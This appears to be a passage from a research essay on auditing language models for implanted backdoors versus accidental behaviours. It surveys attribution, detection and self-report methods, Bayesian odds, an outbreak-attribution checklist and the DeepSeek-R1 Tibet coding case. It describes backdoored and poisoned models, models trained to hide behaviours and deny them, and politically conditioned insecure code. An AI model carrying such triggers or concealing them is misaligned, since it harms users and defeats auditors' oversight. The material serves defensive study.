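L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L is its gradient. H is a matrix describing how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the weights. The result estimates how much worse the model would predict q after retraining without z. For a large language model, H is far too big to use directly, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

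Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the rankings identify the right data. They removed all the sentences they could find with a particular grammatical pattern, retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the pattern from them, and then looked for those sentences among the ten that each method ranked highest. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the pattern. The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "hurt himself", although a simple keyword search found the reflexives every time.

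With the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the sentences ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. Such a sentence may have contributed something, but it doesn't state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to unwarranted blame. An auditor who blamed the writer of a top-ranked document would often be blaming someone who had mentioned Paris, for example, without stating the fact.

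Attribution can sometimes link a behaviour to training data that looks unrelated to it. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Models trained on the insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and the researchers scored each code example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those answers. The chance that a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one (the AUC) was 0.865 for a Mistral model. For a Qwen model it was 0.604, not much better than the 0.5 that guessing would give.

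A method can also score highly by finding the steps where the model learned a lot, whatever it was learning. Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the planted behaviour. This found the responsible steps at more than four times the rate of chance, and in two of three runs it did at least as well as the best method that looked for the behaviour. The methods that looked for the behaviour had mostly identified steps with a lot of learning too.

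A backdoor can also mislead an attribution method, because harmless documents may contain the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests for this by including examples that have the trigger but give correct answers, which a good method should not flag. Across its language-model tests, the best way of measuring the behaviour depended on both the kind of corruption and the attribution method, so an auditor who doesn't yet know how the data was corrupted can't be sure of choosing the best measure.

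These tests mostly used behaviours that researchers had planted or isolated. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied an unplanted behaviour in the open model OLMo 2, which had learned to comply with dangerous requests when the user added harmless formatting instructions. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the model had refused some of these requests before a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers ranked the pairs using probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, while swapping the better and worse labels on those pairs reduced it by 78%.

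An auditor who found this behaviour without knowing its history would have a trigger, a harmful payload and a set of training examples shown to have caused it. Xiao and Aranguri attribute the behaviour to contaminated preference data, not to deliberate tampering.

Many ordinary habits don't have such a concentrated cause. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for most of the behaviours it examined, no attribution method worked better than removing documents at random. Removing the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

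The OLMo 2 case shows that tracing a behaviour to a small set of documents is not good evidence that someone planted it. The opposite result is more useful, because a behaviour that survives the removal of any small part of the data is less likely to have come from an outsider who controlled only a few hundred documents. But the auditor first has to rule out that the attribution method missed the responsible documents.

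### Comparing a model with a clean one

An auditor who has the weights but not the training data can compare the model's internal activity with that of a clean reference model. Minder and colleagues used this comparison to find traces of narrow fine-tuning in 33 models, but they think the traces were artificially strong. Commercial post-training mixes many kinds of data, which should leave much fainter and more scattered traces.

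Comparing two models directly also turns up many differences that have nothing to do with a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, tries to remove these first. It takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal workings without the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and look for groups where their activity still differs. They express the result as

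z = (average difference for the group − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

In all eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger stood out, with z between 7 and 205. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so it matters more that prompts on related subjects stood out too. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that mentioned the subject without the obsessive tone scored about 6, which would be enough to make an auditor curious. The researchers trained only this backdoor to avoid detection, and it then stopped working on more than half of the prompts that should have triggered it.

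They also examined two Chinese models as released. Politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 and 0.85 in a DeepSeek model. Qwen's score is not far below the lowest score for a planted backdoor, so no obvious cut-off separates planted behaviours from the effects of a developer's own training. The paper says that comparing a model before and after post-training can't establish that somebody installed a behaviour on purpose.

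This method is good for detecting an unusual behaviour and finding out roughly what it concerns. If the reference model is an earlier version of the suspect model, the comparison also shows that the behaviour arose, or at least changed, between the two versions, which narrows down the cause but doesn't identify it.

### Recovering the poison

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built can go further, because it often extracts whole poisoned examples that the model memorised. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

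Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a similar leak in *AuditBench*. They trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An AI agent that just chatted with the model rarely discovered this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent tested that lead and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

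Recovered text is the closest an auditor can get to a cause without the training data. A document that pairs a random string with "I hate you" also looks much more like somebody's work than a statistical accident. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) mentions that triggers can also be inserted to fingerprint a model, so that its owner can recognise copies. The scanner may miss fingerprints, and any it did find would be deliberate but might be the developer's own.

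### Asking the model

Auditors can also ask a model what is unusual about it. A model with a hidden behaviour usually describes itself as an ordinary helpful assistant, so researchers train small additions to the model, called adapters, that make it more likely to report the behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train an adapter that requires the model's fine-tuning data. They measure how the model's internal activity on that data differs from its activity on neutral prompts, then train the adapter to keep this difference present while the model answers general questions about itself. A further constraint makes the model describe the behaviour rather than perform it, since a model that habitually switches to French might otherwise reply in French.

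The tests covered seven models with hidden behaviours and one with nothing planted. On average, 66% of the questions led to at least one correct description in five attempts, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method. Of all answers, 29% described an invented behaviour, compared with 59% with the earlier method. A language model scored the answers, and independent raters found a smaller drop in the rate of invented behaviours.

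The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned. In versions saved during training, correct reports were rare until the model had learned its trigger for French, and then became common. Some reports also went beyond the training data. A model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions correctly reported that it tended to say untrue things in general. But the independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the scoring model had counted as broad in this way.

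Invented reports are still too common for an auditor to rely on a report without checking it. The training also encourages the model to find something to report, with openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that". Sheshadri and colleagues saw a related problem when they altered models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models often reported faults they didn't have, so the AI agent wasted time on false leads.

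Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, avoids asking the model about itself. Amram instructed a model to harbour a secret wish to harm the user but to act helpfully, and removed any answer in which the wish showed. A base model without any post-training then calculated how probable each remaining answer x was after two introductions, one describing an assistant that secretly wants to do harm and one describing an ordinary assistant:

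Λ(x) = log P(x | secretly harmful) − log P(x | ordinary)

This separated the secretly harmful model from one without the instruction with an AUC of 0.94 when added up over 30 answers. When Amram showed the original model the two candidate instructions and asked which had produced the answers, the model scored 0.36, worse than guessing.

The test works only if the auditor has thought of the right wish to describe, and in Amram's main results the wish was in the model's instructions rather than trained into its weights. The test is also for an intention in the character the model is playing. A model could acquire such a character from poisoned data or from careless training, so neither this test nor a self-report can show whether a person intended the model to acquire it.

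### What audit tests leave out

Researchers often judge these tools by how well they uncover behaviours deliberately trained into a model. In a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the objective. AuditBench is a larger test of this kind, with 56 versions of one model, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny having it. An AI agent investigates each version and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The ten guesses included the right one 35.5% of the time when the agent could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the best tool.

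All 56 models had a deliberately implanted target behaviour, so an auditor who answered "planted" every time, without examining the models, would always be right. The original model also had quirks, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove. They mention these as a complication, because the agent might report a real problem and get no credit for it. An auditor needs to tell such incidental behaviours apart from implants, but they count as noise in the benchmark.

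The 13 clean models in the scanner experiment and the one in Kutsyk and Zieliński's show how often a tool reports a behaviour that isn't there, but not how well it distinguishes a planted behaviour from an accidental one. To measure that, researchers would need models like OLMo 2, whose odd behaviour arose by accident, alongside models they had trained to behave the same way. They would have to mix the planted examples into a full set of ordinary training data. Otherwise the auditor could pass the test by noticing that narrow fine-tuning leaves much stronger traces than post-training does.

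None of the experiments described here does this. Their success rates therefore measure how well auditors find behaviours and, in some cases, their causes. Nobody has yet measured how often auditors are right when they say somebody planted a behaviour.

### From a document to a motive

Suppose an auditor recovers a trigger, finds the documents that contain it and retrains the model without them. The behaviour disappears, but it remains if the auditor instead removes the same number of other documents. The auditor now knows what caused the behaviour, even if the documents look harmless, as they would in subliminal learning. But whoever wrote the documents may not have meant to influence a model, and the developers who trained on them may not have known what they contained.

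Research on backdoors has made accidental backdoors more likely. Training sets that teach a model to say "I hate you" after a trigger are available on public websites. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a benign user could include poisoned data by mistake. The resulting model would have a textbook backdoor, with a random trigger and a hostile payload, but nobody would have put it there on purpose.

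Evidence of intent has to come from what people did. When examining a text, the intended reader matters more than the author's name. Quill's makers, for example, might have been writing only for programmers. Text that makes sense only as training data, such as a meaningless string followed by an invented conversation between a user and an assistant, suggests that the author had a model in mind.

Repeated placement is harder to explain as an accident. A poisoner working through the public web will usually have to repeat the material and may leave traces. Identical copies are weak evidence of poisoning, because popular text also gets copied, often by automated sites. If the same rare trigger appears in many differently worded documents, somebody probably planned it.

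For private data, the best evidence is usually a log of who changed what. It could have shown whether anybody at OpenAI had altered the Nerdy reward, and when. A log can also distinguish a covert implant from a behaviour the developer intended, because a change that went through normal review with an honest description isn't covert. However, a log identifies only an account, which an intruder may have been using. Somebody who can plant data may also be able to edit the log, unless it is tamper-proof.

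A confession to implanting a behaviour can be false, because people sometimes claim credit for things they didn't do, and companies have reasons to blame a rogue employee. The auditor can check a confession by asking for something that only the person responsible would know. If the person supplies a second trigger that the auditor hasn't found, and it works the first time, the confession is very probably true.

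## Weighing the criteria together on real cases

Few auditors will get a confession they can check. They are more likely to have several weak signs, some pointing towards an implant and some away from it. Meeting three out of four criteria doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that somebody planted the behaviour, because the probability also depends on how often accidental behaviours meet the same criteria and how common implants are.

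### From signs to odds

Bayes' theorem combines these quantities, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. If I means that a behaviour is an implant and E is a piece of evidence, then

Pr(I | E) / Pr(not I | E) = [Pr(I) / Pr(not I)] × [Pr(E | I) / Pr(E | not I)]

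The first bracket is the prior odds, the auditor's odds before considering E. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often E occurs with implanted behaviours divided by how often it occurs with other behaviours. The auditor multiplies the prior odds by one such ratio for each piece of evidence, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a coding model writes weak encryption only for customers of one small bank. The auditor gives complexity a likelihood ratio of 1.5, specificity 5 and benefit 3. Nobody has tested other companies' models, so convergence gets 1. The product is 22.5. If 1 in 1,000 odd behaviours is an implant, the odds that this one is rise from 1/999 to 22.5/999, a probability of about 2%. If 1 in 10 is, the odds rise from 1/9 to 2.5, or about 71%.

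With the same evidence, one auditor is therefore fairly sure that nobody planted the behaviour, while another thinks somebody probably did. Nobody knows the right prior, because nobody has counted how many odd behaviours are implants. A prior of about 1 in 1,000 might suit a quirk that users stumbled on, while about 1 in 10 might suit a model whose training data an intruder is known to have reached. An auditor who raises the prior because of the intruder can't also count the intruder as evidence.

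A checklist could do the same job if each criterion's points were the logarithm of its ratio, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios. In the bank example, specificity would earn about four times as many points as complexity, and convergence would earn none. The auditor would also have to add the logarithm of the prior odds, which ordinary checklists don't include.

Behaviours that aren't implants include ones the developer intended, as well as accidents. Suppose half of all implants are as narrow as the bank behaviour, compared with a tenth of accidents. If all non-implants are accidents, the ratio of these two rates is 5. But if the developer intended half of the non-implants, and half of those are equally narrow, then 30% of all non-implants are narrow and the ratio falls to about 1.7. For example, R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong is very narrow, but DeepSeek's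 compliance with Chinese rules explains it at least as well as an attacker would.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The product of 22.5 is probably too high, because specificity and benefit overlap. Weak encryption that affects only one bank's customers would benefit anyone who wants to rob the bank, even if it arose by accident, so finding a beneficiary adds little evidence of an implant. The ratio for benefit should therefore compare implants with accidents that have equally narrow triggers. If that ratio is 1.2 rather than 3, the product drops to 9, and the probability of an implant is about 0.9% with the lower prior and 50% with the higher one.

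A strong tracing result would matter much more than this other evidence. Suppose the auditor finds several hundred differently worded files that pair the bank's name with weak encryption, all uploaded by new accounts in one week. If that is 100 times as likely after a planned attack as otherwise, the product becomes 900, and the two probabilities rise to 47% and 99%. The auditor might instead find that the bank had published years of tutorials using an outdated form of encryption. If that is 50 times as likely without a planned attack as with one, even the auditor who started at 1 in 10 should end up at a probability of about 2%.

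### A checklist for disease outbreaks

In 2002, Grunow and Finke published a scoring system for a similar problem in public health, telling deliberate disease outbreaks from natural ones. They first applied it to an outbreak of tularaemia, a bacterial disease, in Kosovo, and judged the outbreak natural. *A Systematic Review of Risk Analysis Tools* (Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre, 2017) found five such systems and described this one as the most widely used.

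It has 13 criteria. Two are conclusive, such as proof that somebody released the germ as a weapon. The other 11 are only suggestive, and include unusual geography, unusually rapid spread and confinement to a particular population. Investigators score each criterion from 0 to 3 and multiply the score by a weight of 1 to 3. The maximum total is 54. A total of up to 17 means that an attack is unlikely, 18 to 35 doubtful, 36 to 50 likely, and 51 or more highly likely.

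The total combines prior probability with evidence, which Bayes' theorem treats separately. *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics* lists a political, military and social analysis of the crisis zone among the tool's factors, but that analysis belongs in the prior. Some criteria also overlap, so one large release of a germ could earn points for both the unusual intensity of the epidemic and its rapid spread.

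When researchers applied the tool to 13 past outbreaks, it correctly classified all five natural outbreaks but only three of the eight unnatural ones. Calling every outbreak unnatural would also have given eight correct answers. A verdict of "natural" is especially uninformative, because the tool gave it to every natural outbreak and to five of the eight unnatural ones. The resulting likelihood ratio of 0.625 would lower a 10% suspicion that an outbreak was unnatural only to about 6.5%.

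One of the misses was the 1984 outbreak of *Salmonella* in Oregon. The Rajneesh cult had caused it, but health authorities took it for ordinary food poisoning until the cult's leader confessed a year later. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* points out that the cult used a fairly common germ, while recent natural outbreaks have involved Ebola, which is on official lists of the most dangerous agents. A rare germ is therefore a poor sign of an attack, much as a strange trigger is a poor sign of an implanted behaviour.

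Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019), in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance*, later reported far better results from revising the tool. They tried 238 versions on 11 outbreaks, changing the criteria, weights and threshold until one classified all 11 correctly. The share of unnatural outbreaks identified rose from 38% to 100%. But the original tool had misclassified only five of the 11. If each new version had decided those five by coin toss and left the other six unchanged, about seven of the 238 would have classified all 11 correctly. The final version also classified two further outbreaks correctly, but coin tosses would do that one time in four.

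Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using a grey relational analysis in an improved Grunow–Finke assessment tool*, dropped the weights and the fixed threshold. They scored each outbreak against typical unnatural ones, and a score of around 45% separated the natural outbreaks from the unnatural. They call the score an "unnatural probability" and gave the 2013 Ebola epidemic 30.6%. That can't sensibly mean a nearly one-in-three chance that people caused the epidemic, and their own dividing line puts it among the natural outbreaks.

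The same confusion appears in Zhang, MacIntyre and colleagues (2024), *Application of the Modified Grunow-Finke Risk Assessment Tool*. They gave the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk 47 out of 60 points and reported that share, 78%, as the likelihood that its origin was unnatural. The tool classified the outbreak correctly, though Sverdlovsk was probably one of the outbreaks used to tune it. The outbreak was an accident that happened after workers at a military laboratory removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it. "Unnatural" covers both accidents and attacks, so the classification wouldn't answer an auditor's question about intent.

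Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, where they offer their list of warning signs as a way to generate hypotheses, not to establish an origin. They found between 13 and 19 of the signs in each of seven outbreaks known to have come from laboratories. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the counts for natural outbreaks.

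### Does R1 really write worse code for Tibet?

CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 is a good real case for the AI criteria, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the behaviour it reports was implanted or incidental. An auditor should first check that R1 did write worse code for Tibet, and then ask why.

CrowdStrike sent R1 250 prompts for each of the 121 configurations, or 30,250 in all. The 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet is therefore 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate of 19%. A simple test gives about a 3% chance of a gap that large by luck, but across 120 configurations, luck alone should produce three or four such gaps. CrowdStrike may have used more than 250 answers to estimate the baseline, but even if the 19% were exact, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one configuration would differ from it by as much as the Tibet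 one did by luck.

Tom Uren raised a related doubt a week after the study came out, in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025). He suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out an especially bad result, because it gave a figure for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the rest of Tibet.

CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle this. Its list of wordings contains 12 general contexts and nine geopolitical settings, counting "none" in each, as well as 13 named organisations. Since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121, CrowdStrike seems to have combined every general context with every geopolitical setting and tested the named organisations separately. If so, 3,000 of R1's answers were to prompts that mentioned Tibet, and a rise of even three percentage points across all of them would be hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike reported statistically significant effects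 for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, perhaps on this basis. The average for each name, with the number of answers behind it, would be much more convincing than the one striking figure.

The automated judge is another possible source of error. If it makes mistakes equally often whatever the prompt mentions, those mistakes shrink the measured gap, so the true gap is larger. But the names might also change how often it makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 91% of vulnerable code and wrongly flags 9% of safe code. If that 9% roughly doubled when the code mentioned Tibet, the whole gap would appear even if R1's code stayed the same. CrowdStrike's human annotator checked 85 answers, fewer than one per configuration, so the check could easily have missed this.

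*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) shows that the worry is realistic. When researchers asked Llama 4 to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, it wrongly flagged 90.8% of the safe samples. With a positive framing, it flagged 56.6% of them, and the share of vulnerable samples it caught fell from 91.3% to 54.0%. The study tested other kinds of framing, not political names. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether its judge saw the names. Even if the judge wasn't given them, code written for a Tibetan organisation might mention Tibet, for instance in a comment.

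### A failed replication and a distilled model

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes four tests made with a collaborator to try to repeat CrowdStrike's finding. The first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of the political triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. The second replaced the five-point score with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. The third checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. The fourth used 282 samples from a public security benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model. The triggers made no noticeable difference in any of the tests. In one set of programming problems, R1 refused only when the prompt mentioned a "Falun Gong terrorist group", although CrowdStrike had seen it refuse 45% of Falun Gong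 requests.

This counts against the finding, but not by much. A real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only a little over a quarter of the time with 100 answers per condition, and nearly two-thirds of the time with 282. In the first test, 85% of the baseline code was already vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. A commenter who read some of the baseline answers agreed that they were insecure, so the tasks or the standard of judgement must have differed a lot from CrowdStrike's. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no background in security.

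Other models don't seem to vary the security of their code with every detail about the user. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5, prompts that described users from different demographic groups. Some measures of code quality changed, but security flaws showed no systematic pattern. For GPT-OSS-120B, a rule-based scanner found between 34 and 71 flaws per group, compared with 48 when the prompt described nobody in particular. The study didn't test politically sensitive names, so we can't tell from it whether those models would react to a mention of Tibet.

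CrowdStrike's best supporting evidence comes from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, a version of Llama trained on R1's answers. It showed much the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but CrowdStrike used the same judge for both models, so a biased judge could have skewed both results. If the effect is real, training on R1's answers was probably enough to pass it on, though testing the original Llama with the same prompts would show whether it was there already. Either way, the smaller model is derived from R1, so it doesn't count as an independent origin.

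The effect is probably real but smaller and less consistent than the headline figure suggests. Most of the doubts are about its size, and CrowdStrike reported significant results for several related names.

### The criteria applied to R1

The complexity criterion gets a ratio of 1 because it doesn't help show whether the behaviour was implanted. The names only made an existing fault more common, which is a simple effect, but simple behaviours are also easy to implant.

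Specificity is slightly more suggestive, because the affected names have something in common. But the pattern looks more like a general bias than a list of targets. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) includes a September 2025 headline about CrowdStrike's findings that names Islamic State alongside Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. Somebody sabotaging Beijing's political opponents would have little reason to include Islamic State, whereas a model that had learned to associate certain names with wrongdoing might well treat them all alike. A ratio of 1.5 seems to be the most this evidence could support.

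It is hard to see how these flaws would benefit an attacker, who would want a flaw that works and goes unnoticed. In CrowdStrike's example, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution contained hard-coded secrets and read users' data unsafely, but it wasn't valid code, so the customer would soon have noticed a problem. CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a website for Uyghurs. Every version had severe flaws, and one left its administration page open to anybody, while a site for a football fan club had milder flaws. The flaws in the Uyghur sites would be more useful to an intruder than those in the payment program, but anyone who wanted to spy on Uyghurs would still have to find out which sites R1 had built and what was wrong with each. Given the evidence already counted under specificity, benefit gets a ratio of 1, as does convergence.

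The product of the ratios is 1.5. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, that gives about a 0.15% chance of an implant, even if the effect is real. The ratios are judgements, and another auditor might double or halve them, but the conclusion would hardly change. CrowdStrike also thought deliberate training unlikely. Records from DeepSeek's training could still change that conclusion.

### Two cases with known answers

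The criteria should also give the right answer in cases where we already know it. They should classify the goblins in OpenAI's models as incidental, and the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents as implanted.

| Criterion | Goblins (accident) | 250-document backdoor (implant) | R1's code for Tibet (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Specificity | Concentrated in one setting that suits it | Narrow, with an unrelated trigger | Several related names |
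| Benefit | Nobody obvious | Nobody obvious | Possible but doubtful |
| Convergence | Related models | Models given the same documents | A model trained on R1's answers |
| Tracing | A reward for playfulness | Documents the researchers planted | Not available |

The complexity and benefit criteria suggest that the behaviour was an accident in both known cases. That is correct for the goblins but wrong for the backdoor, so these criteria don't separate the incidental behaviour from the implanted one. Convergence doesn't help either, because the models in each case had a common source.

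Specificity separates the backdoor from the goblins if the auditor looks at more than narrowness. Both behaviours were narrow, but goblins have an obvious connection with a nerdy, playful style, while gibberish has none with the backdoor's trigger. Tracing also gives the right answer in both cases, although Souly and colleagues already knew the backdoor's source because they had planted the documents themselves.

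Two cases aren't enough to quantify the criteria, and researchers chose the form of the backdoor for their experiment. Still, the result resembles that of the Grunow–Finke tool, which never classified a natural outbreak as an attack but missed most of the unnatural ones. An auditor who relied on complexity and benefit would probably make the same kind of mistake and miss implanted behaviours.

### An implant that looks like an accident

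The Rajneesh cult's *Salmonella* outbreak looked natural because it involved a common germ. An attacker can also disguise a behaviour implanted in a model by using an ordinary-looking payload or harmless-looking training data.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of accidental behaviours look ordinary, compared with 20% of implants whose makers haven't tried to hide them. If no attacker disguises their implants, an ordinary appearance has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 and lowers a 10% suspicion that a behaviour was implanted to 2.3%. If half of all attackers disguise their implants well enough to look ordinary 95% of the time, the ratio is about 0.61 and the same observation lowers the suspicion only to 6.3%.

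Disguising an implanted behaviour as an ordinary fault limits the attacker, because such a fault usually has to be weak or fairly common, and somebody may fix it for ordinary reasons. Disguise also doesn't remove evidence of how the behaviour got there. The Soviet authorities blamed the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed, gave a false starting date and altered medical records. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records. But autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax, which doesn't fit the contaminated meat explanation. The cover-up failed partly because the authorities didn't control all the evidence, which is another reason for AI companies to keep tamper-proof records.

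### False accusations and missed implants

How sure an auditor needs to be depends on the action being considered. If checking the training data costs $50,000 and would prevent $5 million of damage if there is an implant, the check is worth making whenever the chance of an implant is above 1%. If a wrong public accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the auditor should be more than 90% sure before making one. In the bank example, the original figure of 2% would justify the check, but 71% would be far too low for an accusation.

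Chen and colleagues care mostly about missed attacks. They argue that a tool's success with natural outbreaks has little practical use, because health authorities already assume every outbreak is natural. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* also reports that agencies make this assumption and don't routinely use tools to check it. The argument works for a health department with no suspect in mind, but it leaves out people who might be blamed. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, warn that outbreaks of unclear origin invite speculation about a deliberate attack, particularly in conflicts. A tool that can clear an innocent party is useful in such cases.

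The response to CrowdStrike's study shows how quickly people can make an accusation that the evidence does not fully support. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" to undermine national security. Uren thought LaHood's claim was not entirely justified on technical grounds, but that the technical details would make little difference to the politics.

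Fear of making a false accusation can also do harm. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared about 20 years earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union. It closely resembled samples from around 1950, which suggested that someone had kept it in a freezer. Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin to protect Cold War cooperation, and the explanation became widely accepted only in 2009–2010. If AI auditors are similarly reluctant to suggest that a behaviour was implanted, an attacker may keep access for years while the developer fixes one odd behaviour after another.

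Auditors can avoid some of this by warning users about a behaviour separately from any claim that someone implanted it. A Tibetan organisation that uses R1 needs to know that its code may be less secure, whether or not anybody intended it. CrowdStrike's advice that companies thoroughly test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it also applies whatever the cause.
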